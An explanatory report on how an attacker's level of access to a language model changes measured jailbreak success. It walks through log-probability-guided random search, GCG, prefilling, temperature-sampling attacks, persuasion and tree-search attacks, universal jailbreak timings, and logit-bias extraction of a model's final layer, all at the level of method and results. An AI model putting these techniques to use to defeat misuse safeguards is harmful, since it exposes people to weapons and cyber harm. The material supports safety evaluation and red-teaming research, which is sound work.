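# How Attacker Access Changes the Measured Robustness of AI Misuse Safeguards

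## Access tiers, safeguards and how attack success is measured

Misuse safeguards are the measures companies take to keep people from using their large language models for serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Researchers test these safeguards by playing the attacker, and the results depend a good deal on what they are allowed to do to the model. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) gave 150 harmful requests to GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that its developer, Z.ai, publishes for anyone to download. The model refused 92% of them. After the researchers edited the model's internal numbers, refusals fell to 17%, and they detected no loss of general ability.

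### How a model works and where its safeguards sit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

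The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again by training the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests until it is by far most likely to begin its response with a refusal. This safeguard is stored in the weights, so any copy of them includes it. The training tends to leave the model's underlying knowledge of the answer in place.

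The other two layers sit around the model. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check a user's message before the main model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it, and block what looks dangerous. Account monitoring tracks a customer's behaviour over time so the provider can find and ban people who keep trying to misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers all of these, along with bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report working attacks.

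A developer keeps all three layers only while it runs the model itself. Customers reach a closed model through the developer's own interface, so the developer can see who is doing what and can restrict or withdraw the service (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). An open-weight model is a file that nobody can recall once people have copied it. A company that hosts such a model for others can add its own filters and monitoring, but users can avoid them by downloading the file and running it themselves.

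### The tiers

An access tier is the set of things an attacker or tester can do to a model. The table lists the six tiers that matter most for misuse testing, with the labels researchers commonly use for them.

| Access tier | What the attacker controls | Safeguard layers still in place | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The wording of messages, over as many turns and retries as the service allows | Refusal training, filters, account monitoring | Black-box |
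| Log-probabilities and sampling settings | Messages and settings such as temperature; the attacker also sees scores for likely next tokens | All three | Grey-box, or "black-box with logits" |
| Prefilling | Messages and the first tokens of the model's answer | Filters and monitoring; refusal training remains, but the answer starts past the point where a refusal would normally begin | None settled |
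| Tools and long context | Very long inputs, and documents, web pages or tool results that the model reads | All three, though filters have much more text to cover | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning API | Training examples that change the weights on the provider's servers | Filters, monitoring and any screening of the training data; refusal training only as far as it survives the new training | Grey-box or white-box |
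| Full weights | Every weight, the software that runs the model, and all its inputs | Only what training left in the weights, which the attacker can change | White-box |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible next token. When a model refuses, a chat user sees only the refusal, while someone who can read log-probabilities can also see whether a compliant opening had one chance in a hundred or one in a million. They can then tell which changes of wording make that opening more likely.

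The relevant defences depend on the attacker's access tier. For ordinary users who send prompts, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists refusal training, rate limits, output filters and abuse monitoring. For attackers who can supply training data, it lists restricted fine-tuning APIs and safety tests after each change to the model.

Most papers group attackers' levels of access into only three categories. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker also gets limited signals such as log-probabilities. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and the gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output.

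Papers differ on what counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. *TASO* (2025), a paper on automated jailbreaks, assumes an attacker who can read log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens from OpenAI's API, and calls this black-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) puts the same access in a separate category, "Blackbox (with logits)", while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify log-probabilities as grey-box. They also classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, whereas Hong and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning as a white-box attack.

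The label "white-box" varies the most in the access it covers. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives its white-box attacker the weights and gradients but rules out both fine-tuning and prefilling. A defence that holds up in that setting has not been tested against fine-tuning, which many real attackers with the weights would try first. To identify the access tier, readers have to check which actions a paper permits rather than rely on the label.

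### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The tester takes a set of harmful requests, runs the attack on each, and has a judge decide whether the model gave a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model. If the attacker gets up to K tries at each request,

ASR = (requests with at least one success in K tries) / (all requests tested).

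The attack success rate is the share of requests, not of attacks, that succeed at least once in K tries, so it rises with K. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% for ten tries, 64% for fifty and 90% for 115, even though the model is equally robust to each try.

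This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If half the requests have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 115 tries succeed on only about 50% of requests, because requests in the second half never succeed. The average single-try success rate therefore does not determine how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two Llama 2 models, sampled 49 times per request under many settings. The single-try rate stayed near 20% across most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

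Repeating a request can itself be an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording and found no successes with one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, a language-model judge found successful answers to half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model with 50 answers per request, at a much higher temperature and on a different set of 160 requests. That is close to the 88% an earlier study reported for the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks, though different judges produced the two figures.

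Some of that 83% comes from the test set, which counts answers to harmless requests as safeguard failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests labelled harmful were not, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category.

The judge can distort the result even more. Low-resource-language attacks, which translate a request into a language that is rare in training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' tests when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. The figure was 2.7% when a language model scored the attacks under stricter instructions. Nguyen and colleagues also read final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% is clearly not a rate of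 harmful answers, but the 2.7% may also be wrong, because nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels in this experiment.

Those stricter instructions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because so many reported successes turned out to be useless to an attacker. A judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

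score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does willing nonsense. Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, on average; their own scoring was off by 0.01. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks which get past refusal training often make the model worse at the task. A usefulness score therefore matters when comparing tiers, since an attack on the weights and an attack on the prompt may damage the model by different amounts.

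Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, independently each time, a model that never complies will have a measured ASR of about 69% after 115 attempts. A high best-of-K ASR is therefore reliable only if the judge's false-positive rate is very low, and papers seldom report that rate for each model and attack.

A newer measure of safeguards is how much work an attacker needs to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for nearly any request in a harmful domain. It looks for jailbreaks that produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. By late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts got past one model's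 safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for another model released six months later. In a 2026 test, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Robustness can also be measured by how much money an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for four leading models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure depends on the attacks FAR.AI ran, and a better attacker might succeed for less. Time measurements have the same weakness, since they depend on who is attacking and what they already know.

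The UK AI Security Institute also compared access types directly, and found that attacking an open-weight model took 20 minutes of expert time, while attacking a well-defended closed model took five hours. This fifteenfold difference can't be attributed to access alone, because the models came from different developers and had different amounts of work put into their defences. The institute also found gaps of at least tenfold between closed providers. To isolate the effect of access, a tester has to use the same model at each level of access.

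### What a result at one tier implies for another

If tier B allows everything that tier A allows and more, an attacker at B can always run the best attack available at A. Against the same system, and with the same time and money, the best possible attack at B must therefore succeed at least as often as the best possible attack at A.

However, experiments measure the best attack that somebody found, not the true worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that testing a defence "requires finding the strongest attack among all possible variations." If the search at tier B was weaker, measured attack success can fall as access rises without contradicting the argument.

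Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attack methods. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the model's weights because it uses gradients to build a string of tokens that it adds to the request. Another rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal and needs only chat access. On the model Vicuna-7B, GCG scored 34% and the persuasive appeals scored 100% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. The comparison favored the appeals, because they were scored on the best of five answers to each request, while GCG had only one. The 34% describes only GCG under one particular budget, not everything an attacker with the weights can do. Anyone who holds Vicuna's weights can also type a persuasive message, so the true figure for the weights tier must also be 100% on these requests and with this judge.

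Chouldechova and colleagues found a more uneven earlier comparison, on Llama 2 13B. An attack that only varied the sampling settings scored 89%, against 31% for GCG, but its score was based on 392 answers per request, while GCG's was based on one.

When access tiers are nested, an attack that works through chat also works for anyone with more access to the same system. If testers with full access fail to break the model, that is evidence that the chat tier is robust, but only if their search for attacks was strong. A successful attack on the weights doesn't show whether the chat tier is robust, because the attack may have relied on access that chat users lack.

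Real tiers are also only partly ordered. Full access to the weights includes reading log-probabilities, writing the start of an answer (prefilling) and fine-tuning, but below that level providers offer different combinations of these. For example, a moderated fine-tuning API may not offer prefilling, and a service that allows prefilling may hide log-probabilities. The filters can also differ, which in effect makes two interfaces to the same model two different systems. Where neither tier contains the other, the inclusion argument gives no bound in either direction, and only experiments can show how their results relate.

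The tester's access tier can also differ from the attacker's. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven downloadable models through text prompts alone, on the grounds that this is how people use a hosted model. This is a fair test for an attacker who is a customer of a hosting company, but for one who downloads the model, the measured attack success rates are at best a lower bound.

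With closed models, testers may have less access than attackers or more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use public products and public information. Those testers therefore have the same access as an ordinary customer. Some testers get more. Charnock and colleagues, who propose standard access levels for outside evaluators, include the option of switching the filters off or testing a version of the model that never had refusal training. They class both as black-box access because the tester still only sends prompts and reads answers. Such a test can reveal what the model knows, or how well one layer of safeguards holds without the others. Success there does not mean that a paying customer could do the same with every layer switched on.

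## Testing through chat alone

A chat-only tester types messages and reads the replies, with the provider's safeguards switched on. The score describes the deployed system as a whole, including the refusal training, the filters and anything else that affects the reply. An ordinary customer who wants to misuse the model faces that same system. (Account monitoring only affects the score if the provider treats the testers' accounts like anyone else's.)

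A score from chat testing measures the model and its filters together. When a harmful request gets a refusal or no reply, the tester usually can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. A well-trained model with poor filters can score the same as a poorly trained model with good ones, even though only the first would keep much protection if run without its filters. Providers can also change a filter without renaming the model, so a score can go out of date quickly.

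Chat access also varies a little between interfaces. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack toolkit that FAR.AI's leaderboard uses. Some of the toolkit's techniques alter earlier turns of the conversation or the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Someone using an API can usually write both, but someone using a chat app usually can't.

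### Why the result is a lower bound

Suppose a tester tries a set T of attacks, out of the set A of all attacks that chat access allows. For the same system, requests, judge and number of tries,

highest ASR among attacks in T ≤ highest ASR among attacks in A.

The left side is what the tester measured, and the right side is the worst case. Trying more attacks can raise the left side but never lower it. If the judge makes no errors, one successful attack proves that the system can be broken, but a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

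Many papers report the average success rate across attacks, which can be far lower than the success rate of the strongest attack. In *SoK*, Hong and colleagues ran 16 prompt attacks on GPT-5.2. The average success rate was 4.7%, but the strongest attack reached 41.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 11.0% and the maximum was 68.0%. Attackers can use the strongest attack they know, so the maximum is a better guide to risk than the average.

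The FAR.AI test gives some idea of how much a search can miss. Its toolkit has 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The 360 test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

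| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2% and 46%. Both searches used the same models and techniques, so the difference came from the expert's skill in choosing combinations.

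Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws leaves open the possibility that many exist. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 draws would still miss every one about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05. In a pool of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 working attacks. The true number is probably far smaller, given that the 500 expert attacks also failed, but random sampling alone can't rule out 300,000. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result for the two strongest models "is not a certificate of safety."

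Two features of the test lower its counts further. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because of their cost, although they consider such attacks particularly effective against the most robust models. Their automated judge also missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against 600 human-labelled attempts, while wrongly counting 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and would not count as universal.

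### How long experts take

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute instead work on one system at a time and invent new attacks when the known ones fail. For two models released six months apart, they took 10 minutes to find an attack on one and more than seven hours on the other, but the two attacks worked about equally well.

The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this change "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of two systems. The ratio partly reflects whether a usable attack was already circulating when testing began, as one was for the first model.

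The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. But the experts spent those seven hours finding the attack, and anyone who obtains the finished version can skip that work.

Robustness can vary just as much within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who read only the biological result would badly overestimate the model's general robustness. Davies thinks this unevenness explains why a model can look very robust in its developer's safety report while people on social media post harmful answers from it within days. Safeguards can be uneven even within one category. The institute found that some models answered certain malicious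 requests without any jailbreak.

Attack time also differed by provider, at about 30 minutes for some of the latest models at the time of the talk and about five hours for others. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones.

The institute's 2026 result for GPT-5.5 fits the same pattern. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests in which the model acts over many steps. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI has since changed. It also can't show a trend when compared with the seven hours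 for biology, because it concerns cyber misuse. A New York Times article from May 2026, republished by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

Automated attacks with nothing more than chat access have also beaten strong deployed filters, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026.

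### Investment and capability

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that smarter models are harder to trick, even though they may better understand what a user is after. It took data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.097, which means that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies described a slight upward trend, far smaller than the fortyfold difference between the two models in the timing test.

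The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. The correlation alone can't establish that, because it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained and effort is only one possible explanation. The gap within a single model is better evidence. A model is equally capable whether the request concerns biology or something else, so capability can't explain why one attack took five hours and the other 10 minutes. Companies had added extra filters and training specifically for biological misuse.

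The institute also mentions a second possible reason for that gap. Some harmful topics have few legitimate uses, so a company can block them firmly without annoying its ordinary customers. The same effort might achieve less against cyber misuse, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. To explain the gaps between providers, the institute again points to effort, and to companies' decisions about which products get their best safeguards. It works closely with several of these companies and is well placed to judge, but it offers no measure of effort to compare with the attack times.

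FAR.AI's results also look like the product of targeted work on biology safeguards. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Timm and colleagues don't establish why, but a general gain in capability would not obviously improve robustness in biology alone.

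### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Expert time is expensive, so many published figures come from automated attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The attacks went through an API that returned only text, with no log-probabilities. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to cybersecurity and child safety.

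An uncensored language model wrote the prompts in three of the four kinds of attack. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, dropped those that got poor results and developed the rest. In iterative refinement, it kept reworking a prompt in response to the target's refusals. In persuasion, it rewrote the request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback. The fourth kind applied fixed disguises, such as encoding the text.

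A scoring model first flagged apparent jailbreaks. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges called the answer harmful.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (part of the test set) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
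| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search, counting only non-empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only non-empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

In Franco's results, tree search had the highest overall success rate against all three models, but the best attack varied by request category and model. For criminal and economic requests, tree search worked best against Opus 4.8, at 11.5% compared with 4.9% for persuasion. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion beat tree search on the same requests, 15.7% to 11.3%. For cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, iterative refinement beat both, at 18.5%.

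A tester who uses only one attack could therefore badly misjudge a model's robustness. With persuasion alone, Fable 5 would look almost unbreakable, but tree search succeeded against it twelve times as often. Fable 5.1 would also look more than twice as easy to break as Opus 4.8, although tree search's success rates against the two were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

The last two rows of the table raise a different problem, because Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost half of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. With those attempts removed, tree search broke Fable 5 nearly as often as it broke Opus 4.8. Franco takes this to mean that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from declining to reply. That is reasonable, but each model replied to a different set of prompts, so the adjusted rates aren't directly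 comparable. The cause of an empty reply hardly matters to an attacker, who can't use it either way, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the model would behave behind a different interface.

The ranking also depends somewhat on the judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most robust model regardless of how many judges' votes Franco required to count an answer as a jailbreak. Fable 5.1 was the least robust when three or more votes were required, and Opus 4.8 was the least robust when one or two were enough.

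Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, because Franco tested it in a later round. The choice of attacking model can change the results substantially. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model that wrote the prompts for one attack, the attack's success rate against the model Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%. Franco is therefore confident in the direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but not in its exact size.

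The measured rates are lower bounds for the API that Franco tested, partly because successes that the first scoring model missed never reached the five judges. The rates may be too high for some products built on these models, because Franco did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a full production system, and expects that these would reduce real-world success.

Franco got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, while FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can hold because the tests counted different things. FAR.AI looked for one attack that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain, while Franco counted every individual success, over a much wider range of harms. A model can give many harmful answers without having a weakness that an attacker could rely on throughout a long project. In cybersecurity,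 which both tests covered, tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of Franco's requests to Fable 5.

### The same prompts on hosted and local models

Chat-only attacks also work on models that anyone can download, so researchers can send the same prompts to closed and open models. Hong and colleagues ran their 16 attacks on six models accessed through an API and on five they ran themselves, with no added defences. Across 100 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded on average 26.5% of the time on the hosted models and 36.8% on the local ones.

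Some of those successes had nothing to do with the attacks, because the models would have answered the plain request anyway. Hong and colleagues therefore also sent each request without an attack. For any model,

ASR with attack = ASR without attack + newly harmful − no longer harmful.

"Newly harmful" is the share of requests that got a harmful answer only after the attack rewrote them, and "no longer harmful" is the share that got one only in their plain form. Adding the first to the share of plain requests that got harmful answers, then subtracting the second, gives the share that got harmful answers under attack. For the hosted models, the averages are 10.3 + 20.4 − 4.2 = 26.5%. For the local models, 36.0 + 21.2 − 20.3 comes to 36.9%, which differs from the actual average of 36.8% because of rounding.

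The last term is unusually large for the local models. They often failed to interpret requests that an attack had encoded or split up, so they gave no harmful answer. Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the plain requests harmfully but only 24.8% of the rewritten ones, so the attacks were less effective on average than asking directly. A low attack success rate on a weak model may only mean that the model couldn't interpret the rewritten request.

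A real attacker would also try the plain request. Adding the first two terms gives the share of requests on which either the plain version or a typical attack succeeds, which is about 31% for the hosted models and 57% for the local ones. This widens the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to more than 26.

Hong and colleagues stress that the attacks produced new harmful answers at similar rates in both groups, 20.4% and 21.2%. But the hosted models had handled more of the plain requests safely, so their new harmful answers made up a smaller share of those requests. Of the requests that a model handled safely in plain form, the attacks drew harmful answers to roughly 23% on the hosted models and 33% on the local ones. By that measure, the local models were less robust to the attacks, as well as more likely to give harmful answers without one.

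These results don't isolate the effect of access. Hong and colleagues warn that the groups also differ in model size, safety training and how providers serve the models. Four of the five local models have only 6 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The hosted group isn't fully closed, because it includes DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 had an average attack success rate of 49.2%, higher than any of the local models, while GPT-5.2, also hosted, had 4.7%.

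## Log-probabilities and sampling controls

An attacker working through chat learns little from each refusal. If a reworded prompt raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in 50,000, the attacker would have to send it tens of thousands of times to notice the improvement. With access to log-probabilities, the attacker could detect it by querying each version of the prompt once.

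The invented figures below follow a prompt through five changes. The temperature is zero, so the model always picks the most likely token.

| Version of the prompt | Probability of a compliant first token | Log-probability | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000001 | −13.8 | Refusal |
| After change 1 | 0.00002 | −10.8 | Refusal |
| After change 2 | 0.0004 | −7.8 | Refusal |
| After change 3 | 0.01 | −4.6 | Refusal |
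| After change 4 | 0.2 | −1.6 | Refusal |
| After change 5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | Compliant opening |

A chat user cannot rank the first five versions of the prompt, because the model refuses them all. Whether the model refused is a yes-or-no fact, so it carries at most one bit of information, and far less when a refusal was nearly certain. An attacker who can see the log-probability of an agreeable opening can rank all five versions, keep each change that raises it, and discard the rest. This log-probability is only a proxy for success, because a model can open agreeably and then refuse or write something useless.

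### Random search guided by log-probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used log-probabilities to guide an attack. They wrote a prompt template by hand and added a string of 25 tokens to the end. At each step, their program randomly replaced a few neighbouring tokens in the string and kept the change if it raised the log-probability of a chosen opening word in the model's reply. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. For harder requests, it could start from a string that had already worked on an easier one. They tested the attack on 50 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10.

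| Model | Template alone | Template, search and reused string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat (7B, 13B and 70B) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (custom template) | 72% | 100% |

Log-probabilities don't explain all of these gains. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the search reached an attack success rate of only about 50% without a reused string, and it also gave the attacker thousands of extra tries.

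The template also mattered a great deal. GPT-4o resisted the standard template completely, and adding search barely helped, but a rewritten template had a 72% success rate without search. The success rate against R2D2, whose training had included GCG attacks, was 12% until Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to a different kind of template, which reached 90% alone and 100% with search.

The attacks that were possible depended on each provider's API design. OpenAI had offered log-probabilities since December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens. This limit was little obstacle to attackers, who could usually write a prompt that brought the word they were targeting into the top 20. Noise was a bigger obstacle, because GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities for identical queries, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

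Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use them to optimise strings directly on Claude. Instead, they took strings they had optimised on GPT-4 and tried them on six Claude models. The strings succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for four of the models, but on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Withholding log-probabilities therefore gave four of the models little protection, because an attacker could use log-probabilities from another company's model. Prefilling, which Anthropic's API allowed, succeeded on 100% of requests for all six.

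GCG, the gradient-based search, optimizes for a similar target. Its gradients let an attacker with the weights shortlist promising token swaps before testing them, whereas random search tries swaps blindly. But earlier papers reported success rates of only 54%, 30% and 38% for GCG on the three Llama-2-Chat models. Those GCG runs used neither the hand-written template nor reused strings, and the figures for the two larger models came from different requests and a different judge. These results don't show that log-probabilities are more useful than gradients, since anyone with the weights can compute both.

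### Changing only the sampling settings

Another kind of attack leaves the prompt alone and changes how the software picks tokens. The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. At temperature T, the probability of token i with logit z_i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Two other settings limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

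Suppose the odds of a refusal over a compliant opening are 9,999 to 1 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds to their square root, about 100 to 1. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one compliant opening rises from 0.5% to 39%.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues applied this to open models in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team sent each of 100 harmful requests unchanged under 49 settings and collected eight answers per setting. One classifier picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 answers to each request, and a second classifier judged it. The large number of answers explains much of the attack's 89% score on Llama 2 13B.

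When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the chance of success per answer fell for many requests as the temperature rose, even though the best-of-49 rate went up. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable even on a single answer. The attacker also doesn't need an unusual temperature. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the success rate was about 42%, based on a rough check by hand.

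The attack looks much weaker in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which reran it on newer models with 12 answers per request and got a harmful answer to at most 9% of requests. The drop from 89% probably has more to do with the smaller number of answers than with chat training. If every answer had the same chance of being harmful, 9% in 12 answers would become 95% in 392. Real requests differ, so the true increase would be smaller, but the gap between the two results is still narrower than it looks. *ShallowDefend* attributes its low figure to its use of chat models, because the attack was designed for models without chat training, but the Llama 2 model behind the 89% was also a chat model.

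Evidence on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, is mixed. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attack success on two safety-trained models rose with temperature, steeply above 0.8 on one benchmark. Top-p and top-k had milder effects. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6 and found only a marginal effect on its own attacks. One of those attacks already had a high success rate at temperature 0, so extra randomness could not raise it much.

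### How providers came to restrict these outputs

In 2024, OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after research that had more to do with trade secrets than misuse. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that log-probabilities could reveal part of a closed model's weights. A model's last layer turns an internal vector g, a list of h numbers, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

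z = W g,

where W is the matrix of that layer's weights. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. Every possible z is a combination of the h columns of W. If an attacker collects the full logits for more and more prompts, the number of linearly independent vectors stops growing at h, which reveals the model's width. The same data also determine W, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

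APIs showed only the top few log-probabilities, but a setting called logit bias made it possible to recover the rest. It let customers add a number B to the logit of any token, for example to steer the model away from a word. A large B pushes token i into the visible top few. If R is the token that would normally come first, and y_i and y_R are the log-probabilities that the API then returns,

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

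Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's logit relative to R's. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. Their data indicated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's width was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated it at 4,096 because they suspected that errors had inflated the figure and that the true width was a power of two.

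A stolen last layer doesn't let anyone run the model or remove its refusals, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the other layers. But the restrictions also affected jailbreaks. OpenAI changed logit bias so that it no longer influenced the returned log-probabilities. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, this disabled two earlier jailbreak searches. Their own search still worked because it didn't need logit bias.

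Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for tighter limits, partly because customers can use the same outputs to detect unannounced changes to a model. Outside safety testers also have reason to detect these changes, since their results apply only to the version they tested.

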